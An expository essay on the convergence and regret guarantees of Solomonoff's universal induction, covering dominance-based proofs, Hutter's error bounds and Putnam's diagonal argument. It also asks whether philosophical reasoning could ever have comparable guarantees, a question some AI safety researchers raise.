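# Convergence and dominance guarantees of universal induction, and whether philosophical reasoning could have similar ones

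## What is universal induction, and why ask for a philosophical counterpart?

Universal induction, or Solomonoff induction, is an idealised method for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, initially gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and revises the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the early 1960s. No computer can carry it out exactly, but people study it because two theorems limit how badly it can do. One compares its predictions with the true probabilities, and the other compares them with the predictions of rival methods.

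Philosophy has no theorem like that. Philosophers argue about free will or the moral standing of insects without any proof that their methods tend towards right answers, or even that they do about as well as some other method would. A few AI safety researchers would like to understand philosophical reasoning much better than this. Universal induction is a useful comparison because researchers turned a vague ideal, learning from experience, into a definition and proved a result about it.

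### Predicting the next bit

Most people who see the sequence 0101 would expect a 0 next, since the bits seem to alternate. But a fair coin also produces 0101 once in sixteen tries on average, and if a coin produced this sequence, a 1 is just as likely. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, states the general problem in terms of a predictor, a rule that takes any finite string of bits and returns a probability for each possible next bit. Using bits loses little generality, because one can encode other data in them. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that classification and curve fitting also become sequence prediction when the aim is to predict the next observation.

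A *probability measure* on sequences is a complete hypothesis about where the bits come from. It is a function μ that gives every finite string x the probability that the sequence begins with x. It has to meet two conditions:

μ(empty string) = 1

μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x) for every string x

The second holds because a sequence that begins with x must go on with either 0 or 1. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then μ(1 | x) = μ(x1)/μ(x). The fair-coin measure gives each string of length n probability 2^(−n). A measure can also describe the strictly alternating sequence 0101…, by giving probability 1 to 0, 01, 010 and so on, and probability 0 to every string that breaks the pattern.

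A measure μ is *computable* if some program can take any string x and any precision n and, after a finite time, print a fraction within 2^(−n) of μ(x). A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has a computable measure. So does a source described by Gács and Vitányi (2011) in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. The definition excludes sources such as a coin whose bias no program can approximate to arbitrary precision.

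### Mixing hypotheses

A person who does not know the true source can hedge by averaging. Choose a list of measures μ₁, μ₂, … and give each a positive weight w₁, w₂, …, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The *Bayesian mixture* is the weighted sum

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

and its prediction for the next bit comes from division, as before: ξ(1 | x) = ξ(x1)/ξ(x).

Suppose the list holds only the fair coin with weight 1/2, the alternating sequence with weight 1/4, and the sequence of all ones with weight 1/4. The string 0101 has probability 1/16 under the coin, 1 under alternation and 0 under all ones, so the mixture gives it 1/32 + 1/4 = 9/32. For 01010 the sum is 17/64, so the mixture's probability that the next bit is 0 is 17/64 divided by 9/32, or 17/18. Nobody has to choose a single hypothesis, because the data change the weights. The first 0 reduces the weight of all ones to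 zero, and each further bit of alternation shifts weight from the coin to alternation. After ten alternating bits, the probability of the expected next bit is above 0.999. If the pattern breaks, the weight of alternation also falls to zero, and from then on the mixture predicts exactly as the coin does.

The sum is at least as large as each of its terms, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x) for every string x and every hypothesis μᵢ on the list. This simple property is known as *dominance*, and Rathmanner and Hutter call it crucial to the convergence results.

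### Description length and the universal mixture

The example leaves open which hypotheses go on the list and what weights they get. Solomonoff uses computer programs to settle both.

The *description length* K of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on a fixed universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a random thousand-digit number with a row of one thousand 9s. A short loop prints the 9s, but a program for the random number generally has to contain the number itself. For a hypothesis ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν.

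K depends on the choice of machine. For any two universal machines, a translator program of fixed length turns programs for one into programs for the other, so switching between them changes every K by at most a constant. For a fixed pair of machines, this constant matters less and less as sequences get longer. But as Sterkenburg points out, if one fixes the sequence first and then chooses the machines, the difference can be arbitrarily large. Rathmanner and Hutter regard the machines that cause this problem as aberrations and assume a "natural" one, but admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural.

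The *universal mixture* M is then the Bayesian mixture in which each hypothesis ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)):

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

Each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight. The weights add up to at most 1 if we adopt the convention that no valid program is the beginning of another. Dominance then becomes M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

No program can list exactly the computable measures, so the standard definition lets ν range over a wider class. Its members are *semimeasures*, for which ν(x0) + ν(x1) may be less than ν(x). The difference is the probability that a program prints x and then runs forever without printing anything more. A program only has to produce a rising series of approximations to ν(x), and need not compute it to a stated precision. The class includes every computable measure and M itself.

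A second definition gives the same thing up to a constant factor. It defines M(x) as the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when its input is an endless run of fair coin tosses. A particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2^(−n), so a program ten bits longer than another contributes about a thousandth as much. The preference for simple hypotheses comes from treating all inputs of the same length alike, without anyone adding it by hand. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a justification of Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable. Sterkenburg doubts this, because many random inputs other than fair coin tosses generate the same family of mixtures without the neat link to program length. He argues that dominance is what provably makes the predictions good, and that it is unclear what simplicity adds.

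After n zeros in a row, the probability M assigns to a 1 coming next is, for most n, roughly 1/n up to logarithmic factors. Levin (2010), in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, a translation of his 1971 dissertation, warns against reading too much into such figures. After ten thousand years of sunrises, the chance of no sunrise tomorrow would be near one in 3,650,000 only for someone who knew nothing else about the sun.

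### From a conjecture to a theorem

Solomonoff studied at the University of Chicago, where the philosopher Rudolf Carnap taught probability and was trying to build a logic of induction. In the summer of 1956, Solomonoff attended the Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name. Gács and Vitányi recount that John McCarthy, one of the organisers, thought every mathematical problem could be recast as finding the input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff replied that predicting the rest of a sequence from its beginning did not seem to fit. McCarthy wondered whether the output of a machine that printed the beginning and kept going might be a reasonable continuation.

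A technical report followed in 1960, then a long two-part paper. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed several models of prediction, including one in which prior probabilities depend on the lengths of inputs to a universal machine. He wrote in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented." According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), he could then only speculate that the method was about as good as most others.

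Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, supplied the rigorous framework in 1970 and 1971. His dissertation contains the theorem that the wider class has a member that dominates all the others, and the remark that the computable measures have no such member. In 1978, fourteen years after the main paper, Solomonoff used dominance to prove that the predictions converge. This was the first real guarantee for his method, and finding the right class of hypotheses made it possible.

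Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes universal induction as a competition against all effective prediction strategies, and works with a different class of hypotheses that also has a dominating member.

### Two guarantees

The results use two measures, log loss and regret. The *log loss* of a prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The *regret* of one predictor relative to another is its total loss minus the other's total loss on the same sequence. In the toy example above, the mixture's loss on the string 0101 was about 1.83 bits and the alternating hypothesis's loss was zero, so the mixture's regret relative to that hypothesis was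 about 1.83 bits.

The first guarantee, *reliability*, is that if a computable measure μ generates the sequence, then with μ-probability 1 M's probabilities converge to those of μ, and the expected sum of the squared errors over the infinite sequence is finite. The second, *optimality*, is that on every sequence, whatever its origin, M's total log loss exceeds that of any predictor ν in its class by at most K(ν) bits.

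Reliability and optimality guarantees differ in what they assume to be computable. Gács and Vitányi start from the fact that no method can succeed on all sequences, so a theorist can justify one either by restricting the sources that the sequence may come from or by showing that the method does nearly as well as any other in some wide class. A reliability guarantee takes the first approach. It concerns the world's true probabilities and assumes that the world is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter find that assumption very weak, since every physical system they know of appears to satisfy it. Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate, and cites the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that nature, as far as Schervish knows, does not share statisticians' computational limits. An optimality guarantee restricts the competing methods to computable ones and assumes nothing about nature. It is easier to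 believe that any method a person could devise is computable than that the world is.

A sequence built to defeat M shows how much reliability and optimality differ. Suppose somebody who can see M's probabilities always chooses the next bit to be whichever M gives the lower probability. M then loses at least one bit at each step, and so at least 1,000 bits over the first 1,000 steps. No computable source can produce this sequence, because M would eventually predict such a source well, so the reliability guarantee does not cover it. The optimality guarantee does. A predictor that always answers 1/2 loses exactly 1,000 bits over those steps, so M loses at most 1,000 plus the description length of the fair coin. M predicts very badly here, but any rival ν loses at least 1,000 − K(ν) bits, so no rival with a short description does much better.

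Optimality also guarantees less than it may seem to, because it bounds total regret rather than the error of each prediction. Kusum discusses sequences in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule, and cites a result of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that M in its ordinary form can fail to learn this seemingly easy pattern. A version of M rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1 does learn every computable sub-pattern of this kind. M's failure is consistent with the regret bound, because gains on the odd bits must offset its losses on the even ones, up to a constant.

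Anyone who wants a guarantee for another kind of reasoning faces the same choice between reliability and optimality. A reliability theorem needs a truth for the reasoner to approach, but an optimality theorem doesn't, as long as there are rivals and some way to score them.

### Where the philosophical question comes from

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai (2023) describes coming to the question through universal induction. He writes that at about twenty he thought Bayesian probability with the universal prior (the weights 2^(−K) above) was an elegant solution to the philosophy of science. Puzzles about copying and forgetting made him doubt this and led him to decision theory, the study of rational choice. Decision theory was also hard, and it seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, so he turned to *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is, how people do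 it and what makes it succeed.

In the discussion below his *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai says he wants to understand what people are doing when they do philosophy at least as well as we now understand doing mathematics or science. In mathematics a proof can settle a dispute, whereas he pictures philosophy as endlessly open to revision. Universal induction is the obvious candidate for this kind of understanding of science, though Dai sees a gap in the current account of science too. He does not explicitly ask for a convergence theorem.

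His reason is practical. He thinks a powerful AI, or a civilisation of humans and AIs, would probably waste value on an astronomical scale if it acted on wrong philosophical ideas. Solving metaphilosophy is one way to try to prevent that.

Alex Zhu's *My take on agent foundations* (2018) comes closer to asking for a formal guarantee. Agent foundations is mathematical research on idealised reasoners at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Zhu thinks its purpose is to find formal specifications of good reasoning, which he calls "metaphilosophical competence", though he notes that MIRI has not endorsed this reading. His main example is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them without limit. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but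 Zhu values it mainly as proof that the standard can be met, which makes it possible to ask whether any other reasoning process meets it too.

A reader objected in a comment on the post that this kind of work improves rationality in general, and that MIRI could solve every open problem on its list and still not know how to build an AI that is good at philosophy. Zhu agreed that his term combined several abilities. But he suspected that they aren't sharply separate, because he sees philosophy as a special case of fitting hypotheses to data, where the data are sparse, noisy intuitions about what our concepts should mean. If he is right, philosophy may be closer to sequence prediction than it seems. The reader replied by asking where the intuitions come from, since people's intuitions differ and having good ones seems to be a large part of philosophical skill.

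No one has proved any such guarantee of reliability or optimality for philosophy, and few have tried. Dai wrote in 2023 that he was making little progress on his own and that virtually nobody else seemed interested. When a commenter suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, and so nothing for a theory of it to describe, Dai replied that this was definitely possible and that he wished more people were studying it.

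## How does dominance turn into a bound on errors?

The proofs of optimality and reliability are short, and both start from dominance. A similar proof for philosophical reasoning would need a replacement for each thing these proofs use.

As a running example, take a source μ with description length K(μ) = 1000 bits, about the length of a 125-character program. M gives μ an initial weight of 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). The bounds depend on the logarithm of this weight, so they involve 1000 rather than 10^301.

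### From a sum to a regret bound

As a sum of non-negative terms, M(x) is at least as large as any one of them:

M(x) ≥ w(ν)·ν(x), where w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

What makes dominance useful is that w(ν) does not depend on x. On a long string M(x) and ν(x) are usually both tiny, but M(x) never falls below the same fixed fraction of ν(x), however long the string gets. (With the coin-toss definition of M, every bound derived from dominance grows by a constant that depends on the universal machine.)

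The link to prediction comes from multiplication. A predictor's probability for a whole string is the product of the probabilities it gave to each bit in turn. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the predictor's total log loss on x is just −log of the probability it gave to x as a whole. Taking logarithms in the dominance inequality and changing signs gives

−log M(x) ≤ −log ν(x) + K(ν)

The left side is M's total log loss, and the right side is ν's total log loss plus K(ν) bits. M's regret relative to ν is therefore at most K(ν). Sterkenburg states that any Bayesian mixture's regret relative to its i-th predictor is at most −log w(i).

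The regret can approach this limit or reach it, as the small mixture of a fair coin, alternation and all ones shows. Alternation had weight 1/4, so the mixture's regret relative to it can never exceed 2 bits. On 0101 the regret is 1.83 bits, and it approaches 2 as the alternation continues, because the coin's contribution to the sum shrinks towards zero. The coin had weight 1/2, so the limit relative to the coin is one bit. If the pattern breaks, the regret equals that limit, because the other two hypotheses drop out and the mixture gives the string half the probability that the coin does.

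The inequality holds for every individual string x, however x was produced, and not just on average or with probability 1. If a rival has a 1000-bit description, M's total loss over a million bits exceeds the rival's by at most 1000 bits, which averages to at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

Rivals can still beat M. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* notes that on a sequence of all zeros, a program that prints zeros has no loss, while universal induction has some. A more worrying rival is a program with the data written into it. Such a program exists for any string of a million patternless bits, and it predicts the string perfectly. But its description is about a million bits long, so the bound allows M about a million bits of regret, which is about what a predictor that always answers 1/2 would have.

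Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that being outperformed by a clairvoyant predictor should not bother anyone, because nobody could have identified it in advance. They study a version of universal induction that starts with access to all the information its user has. They prove that its regret relative to any predictor is at most the amount of information that the predictor shares with the data, so another predictor can do better only to the extent that it has some of the answers built in.

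The regret bound concerns only total loss, so, as Sterkenburg points out, the mixture need not converge to the right bits on a sequence even if some predictor in the class does.

### When the source is computable

The reliability guarantee assumes that a computable measure μ generates the sequence. Then μ is one of the hypotheses in M, so the regret bound holds with μ as the rival. Solomonoff's 1978 theorem turns this into a bound on the distance between M's probabilities and the true ones. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* gives a simplified proof.

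Suppose that after some history μ gives probability y to the next bit being 1, and M gives it probability z. The *relative entropy* of this step is

d = y·ln(y/z) + (1 − y)·ln((1 − y)/(1 − z))

This is M's expected extra log loss at this step compared with μ. It is zero when z = y and positive otherwise. The natural logarithm is customary here, so the loss is measured in nats, and one bit equals ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. If the true probability is 2/3 and M's is 1/2, d is about 0.057.

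Now add up the expected values of d over the first n steps. As with log loss, the logarithms of the one-step ratios combine into the logarithm of a single ratio for the whole string. The total is

H = E[ln(μ(x)/M(x))]

where x is the first n bits and E averages over the strings that μ might produce. By dominance, μ(x)/M(x) is at most 2^K(μ) for every x, so its logarithm is at most K(μ)·ln 2. An average of numbers that never exceed K(μ)·ln 2 cannot exceed it either. Hence H ≤ K(μ)·ln 2, whatever n is. For the 1000-bit source this comes to about 693. It is the regret bound again, averaged over the sequences that μ generates.

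The last step uses *Pinsker's inequality*, a standard result that for bits takes the form

2(y − z)² ≤ d

With y = 2/3 and z = 1/2 the left side is 0.0556 and the right side 0.0566, so little gets lost here. Each squared error is at most half the relative entropy of its step, and summing over all steps gives Solomonoff's theorem:

expected total of (μ(1 | history) − M(1 | history))² ≤ K(μ)·ln 2 / 2

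For the 1000-bit source the total is at most about 347, and this covers the entire infinite sequence.

Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives the bound as K(μ)·ln 2, without the division by 2. It covers any finite alphabet and sums the squared errors over all the symbols. With two symbols, the squared error for 0 equals the squared error for 1, so the sum counts it twice.

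M's probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1, so Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, rescales them to add up to 1. Rescaling never lowers the probability of a string, so dominance still holds. He reports that Péter Gács proved the theorem without rescaling, but with a larger constant.

### Why a finite total forces convergence

Each step at which M's probability is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to a total whose expected value is at most 347, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 34,700. For errors of 0.01 or more, the limit is about 3.5 million steps. Hutter also shows that the probability of more than 3.5 million steps with errors above 0.1, a hundred times the limit on the expected number, is below 1%.

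The expected total squared error is finite, so the total itself is finite with probability 1. If it were infinite with some positive probability, its expected value would be infinite too. When the total is finite, the individual errors must converge to zero, because infinitely many errors above any fixed positive size would add up to infinity.

A finite total expected squared error is a stronger guarantee than an expected squared error that tends to zero. Suppose a predictor makes an error of size 1 at step t with probability 1/t, independently at each step. Its expected squared error tends to zero, but the total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite, and with probability 1 the predictor makes infinitely many errors. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the total is finite, and with probability 1 the errors eventually stop.

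The theorem bounds the total error but not when the errors occur. Solomonoff's remark that the individual errors must decrease faster than 1/n is true on average but not necessarily at each step, because the errors could come at increasingly rare intervals. Suppose M is exactly right except at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the k-th of these exceptions has squared error 1/k². The total is about 1.6, but at step 1,024, the tenth exception, the squared error is 0.01, about ten times 1/n. Somebody who has watched M predict a million bits cannot tell how much more error the bound allows. Even the bound itself is usually unknown because, as Solomonoff says, one does not normally know the description length of the source.

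### Sources and predictors that nearly fit

Hutter shows that a similar bound holds when the true source is not in the class, as long as the total relative entropy between it and some member of the class never exceeds a constant c. The bound then uses that member's weight and adds c.

Solomonoff gives a more general theorem in which the guaranteed fraction can vary with the length of the string. If a predictor gives every string of length n at least a fraction α(n) of its true probability, then its expected total squared error over those n steps is at most ½·ln(1/α(n)). For example, if α(n) = 1/n, the expected total over the first million steps is at most about 6.9.

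A predictor can be close to the ideal mixture M without dominating the hypotheses in M's class. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) examines how much of the theory carries over to learned predictors such as language models, which at best approximate M. It considers a predictor whose expected log loss exceeds M's by at most a small amount η when the data come from M. The predictor's total squared error is finite on every source in the class, but for infinitely many sources μ the worst case is of order η·2^K(μ), which is about η·10^301 for a 1000-bit source.

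The predictor behind this result copies the mixture's predictions except after one beginning to which the mixture assigns a very low probability, say 2^(−40). After that beginning, it predicts 1/2 for the next billion steps. Because the beginning is so improbable under the mixture, this change adds less than a thousandth of a bit to the loss expected under the mixture. But if the true source is deterministic and starts this way, the predictor's predictions don't improve for a billion steps. Li and Teng also show that the extra error, averaged over sources according to their prior weights, is only of order η. So an approximation can be excellent on average and still be useless on particular sources with low prior weight.

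### Counting wrong guesses

For a deterministic source, one that produces a single fixed sequence, the regret bound limits the number of wrong guesses made by someone who always guesses the bit to which M gives the higher probability. Whenever the guess is wrong, M gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it lost at least one bit. The true hypothesis has no loss, so M's total loss is at most K(μ). If K(μ) is 1000 bits, there are therefore certain to be at most 1000 wrong guesses, however long the sequence runs.

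Hutter shows by a counting argument that a limit of this kind cannot be improved in general. The argument uses 2^1000 sequences, one for each possible beginning of 1000 bits. For any fixed method of guessing, the first 1000 guesses are all wrong on one of these sequences. A mixture that gives the sequences equal weights makes at most 1000 wrong guesses on any of them, so no method has a better worst case than this mixture.

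If the source is random, even somebody who knows μ will sometimes guess wrong, so the fair comparison is with that person. Let E_μ be the expected number of errors made by an informed guesser, who always picks the bit that μ makes more probable. Let E_M be the expected number for someone who uses M in the same way. Hutter (2000), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that Solomonoff's theorem does not settle how much these numbers can differ. He considers guessers who choose at random according to their probabilities. If the informed guesser's chance of error fell as 1/n² and the other's as 1/n, the informed guesser would make finitely many errors on average and the other infinitely many. Yet the sum of the squared differences between these chances would be finite, as the theorem requires.

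Hutter closes this gap. For people who always pick the more probable bit, he proves that

E_M ≤ E_μ + H + √(4·E_μ·H + H²)

where H is the total relative entropy from before, at most about K(μ)·ln 2.

For bits, extra errors can occur only at steps where the guess based on M differs from the informed guesser's. Suppose that at such a step the informed guesser's bit has true probability (1 + a)/2. The guess based on M is then more likely to be wrong by a. M gives the informed guesser's bit a probability of at most 1/2, so M is off by at least a/2, and by Pinsker's inequality the step contributes at least a²/2 to the relative entropy. The total relative entropy over all steps is at most H.

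The amount of H used at each step depends on the square of the disadvantage a, so many small disadvantages use less of H than a few large ones with the same total. If the guesses differ at Q steps on average, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the extra errors E_M − E_μ to √(2QH). At least one guess is wrong at each of these steps, so Q is at most E_M + E_μ. Substituting this for Q and solving for E_M gives Hutter's bound.

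If the informed guesser makes a million errors on the 1000-bit source, where H is at most 693, the formula limits M to about 53,000 extra errors, or 5.3% more. After 100 million errors by the informed guesser, the limit is about 527,000, or 0.5% more. The number of extra errors may keep growing as the informed guesser's errors increase, but the ratio of the two error counts tends to 1. For a deterministic source, E_μ is zero and the formula gives 2H, or about 1,386, which is weaker than the limit of 1000 from the direct argument.

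Only an unusual source would produce close to 53,000 extra errors. The disadvantages would have to be spread over about two million steps, and at each step the better guess would have a true probability of only about 51.3%. A choice of the worse guess is then hard to correct because that guess is almost as likely to be right as the better one.

Hutter extends the result from wrong guesses to decisions. In his example, carrying an umbrella has a loss of 0.1 if it is sunny and 0.3 if it rains, while wearing sunglasses has a loss of 0 if it is sunny and 1 if it rains. Taking the umbrella therefore has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of rain is above 1/8. For any losses between 0 and 1, a bound of the same form holds with total expected losses in place of error counts, provided that the decisions do not affect the sequence, as when carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather.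 His proof does not cover the many actions that change what happens next.

### A betting game

Hutter applies the error bound to a game with two dice. One die has four black faces and two white, and the other has two black and four white. In each round a dealer throws one of them, chosen by a deterministic rule that the player does not know, such as using a particular die whenever the corresponding digit of π is 7. The player pays $3 to guess the colour and gets $5 back if the guess is right, so the player must guess right in three of every five rounds to break even.

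A player who knew the rule and always guessed the more likely colour would be right two times in three and earn an average of 33 cents per round. A player who also knew the rule but guessed each colour as often as it is likely to come up, for example guessing black two thirds of the time when the mostly black die is in play, would be right only five times in nine and lose an average of 22 cents per round. The player who does not know the rule should therefore bet on whichever colour has the higher probability under M, rather than choose at random according to M's probabilities.

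Hutter calculates from the error bound that this player's expected total profit becomes positive after at most about 330·ln 2·K(μ) rounds, or 229 rounds per bit in the description of the dice and the rule. He expects a few thousand rounds to be enough if the rule is fairly simple. For a description of 1000 bits, the bound is about 229,000 rounds, and by then the informed player would expect to be $76,000 ahead.

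This is too pessimistic, because the general bound allows for probabilities very close to 1/2, and here they are always 1/3 or 2/3. Hutter shows that the number of extra errors stays finite whenever the true probabilities keep some fixed distance from 1/2. In the dice game, each guess that differs from the informed player's adds at least 1/18 to the relative entropy, which can total at most 693. There can therefore be at most about 12,500 such guesses on average, and each raises the chance of an error by 1/3, which gives at most about 4,200 extra errors, however long the game lasts. These cost the player at most about $21,000, so the expected profit becomes positive after at most about 62,000 rounds.

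### What the proof needs

The derivations use four things: a countable class of hypotheses, a prior fixed in advance, a loss, and an observed sequence.

The class has to be *countable*, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, because every hypothesis needs a positive weight and the weights may not add up to more than 1. At most ten hypotheses can have a weight of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have a positive weight. The set of all probability measures is far larger. Most of its members would get weight zero, and for them dominance would mean only that M(x) is at least zero, which is always true. The proof uses computability only to make the class countable, since there are countably many programs. Hutter's theorems hold for any countable class that contains the true source. He also treats smooth families with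 continuous parameters, such as coins of every possible bias, but there the bound on the total error grows with the logarithm of n.

Each hypothesis must also give a probability for every bit. A rule that fixes the labels in a classification task but gives no probabilities for which objects will appear is therefore not a hypothesis, even if it is computable. Kusum treats such a partial rule as a family of probability measures that agree with it. For a different universal mixture, which uses a device called a reflective oracle, Kusum proves convergence and bounds the expected total squared error in terms of the length of the rule's description.

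The prior must not depend on the data. If we could choose the weights after seeing x, we could give all the weight to the hypothesis that fit x best, and the term −log w would be zero even though we had predicted nothing.

Treating all possibilities alike doesn't avoid the choice either. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an unknown function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Suppose we learn that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0. But 19^16 functions fit these data, and equally many of them give each possible value at 0. Someone who starts with equal weights on all functions will still give equal weight to every possible value at an input they haven't seen, however many examples they see.

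The proof works for any positive weights w(ν), not just 2^(−K(ν)), with −log w(ν) in place of K(ν). Hutter also proves that a mixture with any such weights is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other predictor does at least as well under every hypothesis in the class and better under one. Such a predictor would have a lower average loss than the mixture, with the hypotheses weighted by the prior, but the mixture's average is already the lowest possible. Pareto-optimality is therefore a rather weak property, since it holds for sensible and silly priors alike. The prior determines which sources M learns quickly, and a badly chosen one may give a limit on errors that is finite but far too large to be useful.

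The regret bound for arbitrary sequences relies on log loss, which turns the probability of a whole string into a sum of losses on its bits. No similar bound holds for the number of wrong guesses. If an opponent always picks the bit with the lower probability under M, every guess based on M is wrong. Always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time, so after n steps, someone using M has made at least n/2 more errors than someone using the better of these two strategies. Hutter's bound on wrong guesses avoids this problem only by assuming that the source is computable.

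The proof uses the observed sequence both to condition M's predictions on the earlier bits and to score each prediction against the bit that follows. Solomonoff extends his theorem to a setting that looks closer to philosophy, in which a predictor receives questions and has to give probabilities for the answers. If an unknown process with a k-bit description produces the answers, the expected squared error, summed over every symbol of every answer, is less than k·ln 2. The questions can come in any order, and the predictor does not have to predict them.

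The bound still holds if the questions suddenly turn from algebra to linguistics, even though a predictor trained on algebra would surely do badly. Solomonoff explains that a process able to answer questions on both subjects has a longer description than one that answers only algebra questions, so k is larger and the bound allows more errors. The predictor does need to receive the correct answers. Hutter suggests that the theory could be extended to cases where each correct symbol arrives a fixed number of steps late, but it still has to arrive, and philosophers seldom get comparable feedback.

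## Why can no method that can be run have the same guarantee?

M has both guarantees, but no program can compute its predictions. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no method a computer can run has these guarantees. He read Carnap's inductive logic as an attempt to design a universal learning machine, which he said should eventually pick up any pattern that a program can generate and should itself be computable. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) reconstructs the proof that no method meets both conditions and examines attempts to get around it.

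### Putnam's diagonal argument

Let p be any predictor that a program can compute. Someone who has the program can build a sequence, called p's *diagonal sequence*, one bit at a time. At each step they run p on the bits so far, write a 1 if p gives 1 a probability below 1/2, and write a 0 otherwise. So p gives each bit of the sequence a probability of at most 1/2.

This is easy to try on Laplace's rule of succession. After n bits, k of which were ones, the rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1.

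| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit written next | Probability the rule gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

For Laplace's rule, the diagonal sequence alternates between 0 and 1. The rule never learns this sequence because it uses only the counts of ones and zeros, not their order. The small mixture of a fair coin, alternation and all ones learns alternation, but it has its own diagonal sequence. It gives 1 a probability of 1/2 at the first step and 3/4 after a 0, so its diagonal sequence starts with 00. Those two zeros eliminate alternation and all ones, leaving only the coin, and the sequence continues with zeros forever. If we add all zeros to the mixture, with weights of 1/2 for the coin, 1/4 for alternation and 1/8 for each of the two constant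 sequences, the diagonal sequence becomes a 1 followed by endless zeros.

The argument works for every computable p because the diagonal sequence is computable as well. A program for it needs only p's program and a short routine that compares p's probability with 1/2. (A program that computes p to a stated precision may be unable to recognise an exact tie. But it can always write a bit to which p gives at most 0.51, which does nearly as much damage.)

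So p is unreliable on at least one computable sequence, and it isn't optimal either. A rival that prints the diagonal sequence has no loss, while p loses about one bit at every step, so p's regret grows without limit. The sequence can also be simple. If p has a 1000-bit description, the description of its diagonal sequence is longer only by the fixed length of the routine.

The same construction shows that M is not computable (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*). If M were computable, a program could produce the sequence that defeats it. M would give the first t bits of this sequence a probability of at most 2^(−t), but dominance would keep that probability above a fixed positive bound. If the sequence had a 1000-bit description, the bound would be 2^(−1000), and the two limits would conflict from step 1,001 onwards.

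Carnap thought Putnam asked for too much. Putnam's example of a pattern was a sequence in which the prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods must be able to establish it too. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider a law like that. He wanted to consider only laws of "finite span", in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it.

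With a restriction like Carnap's, a method that can be run can have guarantees of this kind, but only for a smaller class of predictors than M's. One such class is the predictors computable within a fixed time limit, such as n² steps for a string of length n. A program can list them all by running every program and substituting a prediction of 1/2 whenever one exceeds the limit. The mixture over this list is computable and has both guarantees relative to the list. Its own diagonal sequence is computable too, but not within the time limit.

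Putnam believed that another method, the *hypothetico-deductive method*, could meet both of his conditions. In his version, people propose hypotheses over time, and the method predicts with the earliest proposal that fits all the data so far. If somebody proposes a true computable hypothesis, the method eventually settles on it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, objects that this only moves the difficulty to the supply of hypotheses. No program can generate every computable hypothesis and nothing else. If a program does supply the hypotheses, the diagonal argument applies to the program and the method together. If they come from outside, perhaps from human creativity, a Bayesian mixture could use them equally well. Nobody knows whether human creativity can supply hypotheses that no program could.

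### A class that contains its own universal member

The mixture of all computable measures is not itself computable, since otherwise it would fail to predict its own diagonal sequence. Levin solved this by enlarging the class of computable measures until it contained a mixture of all its members.

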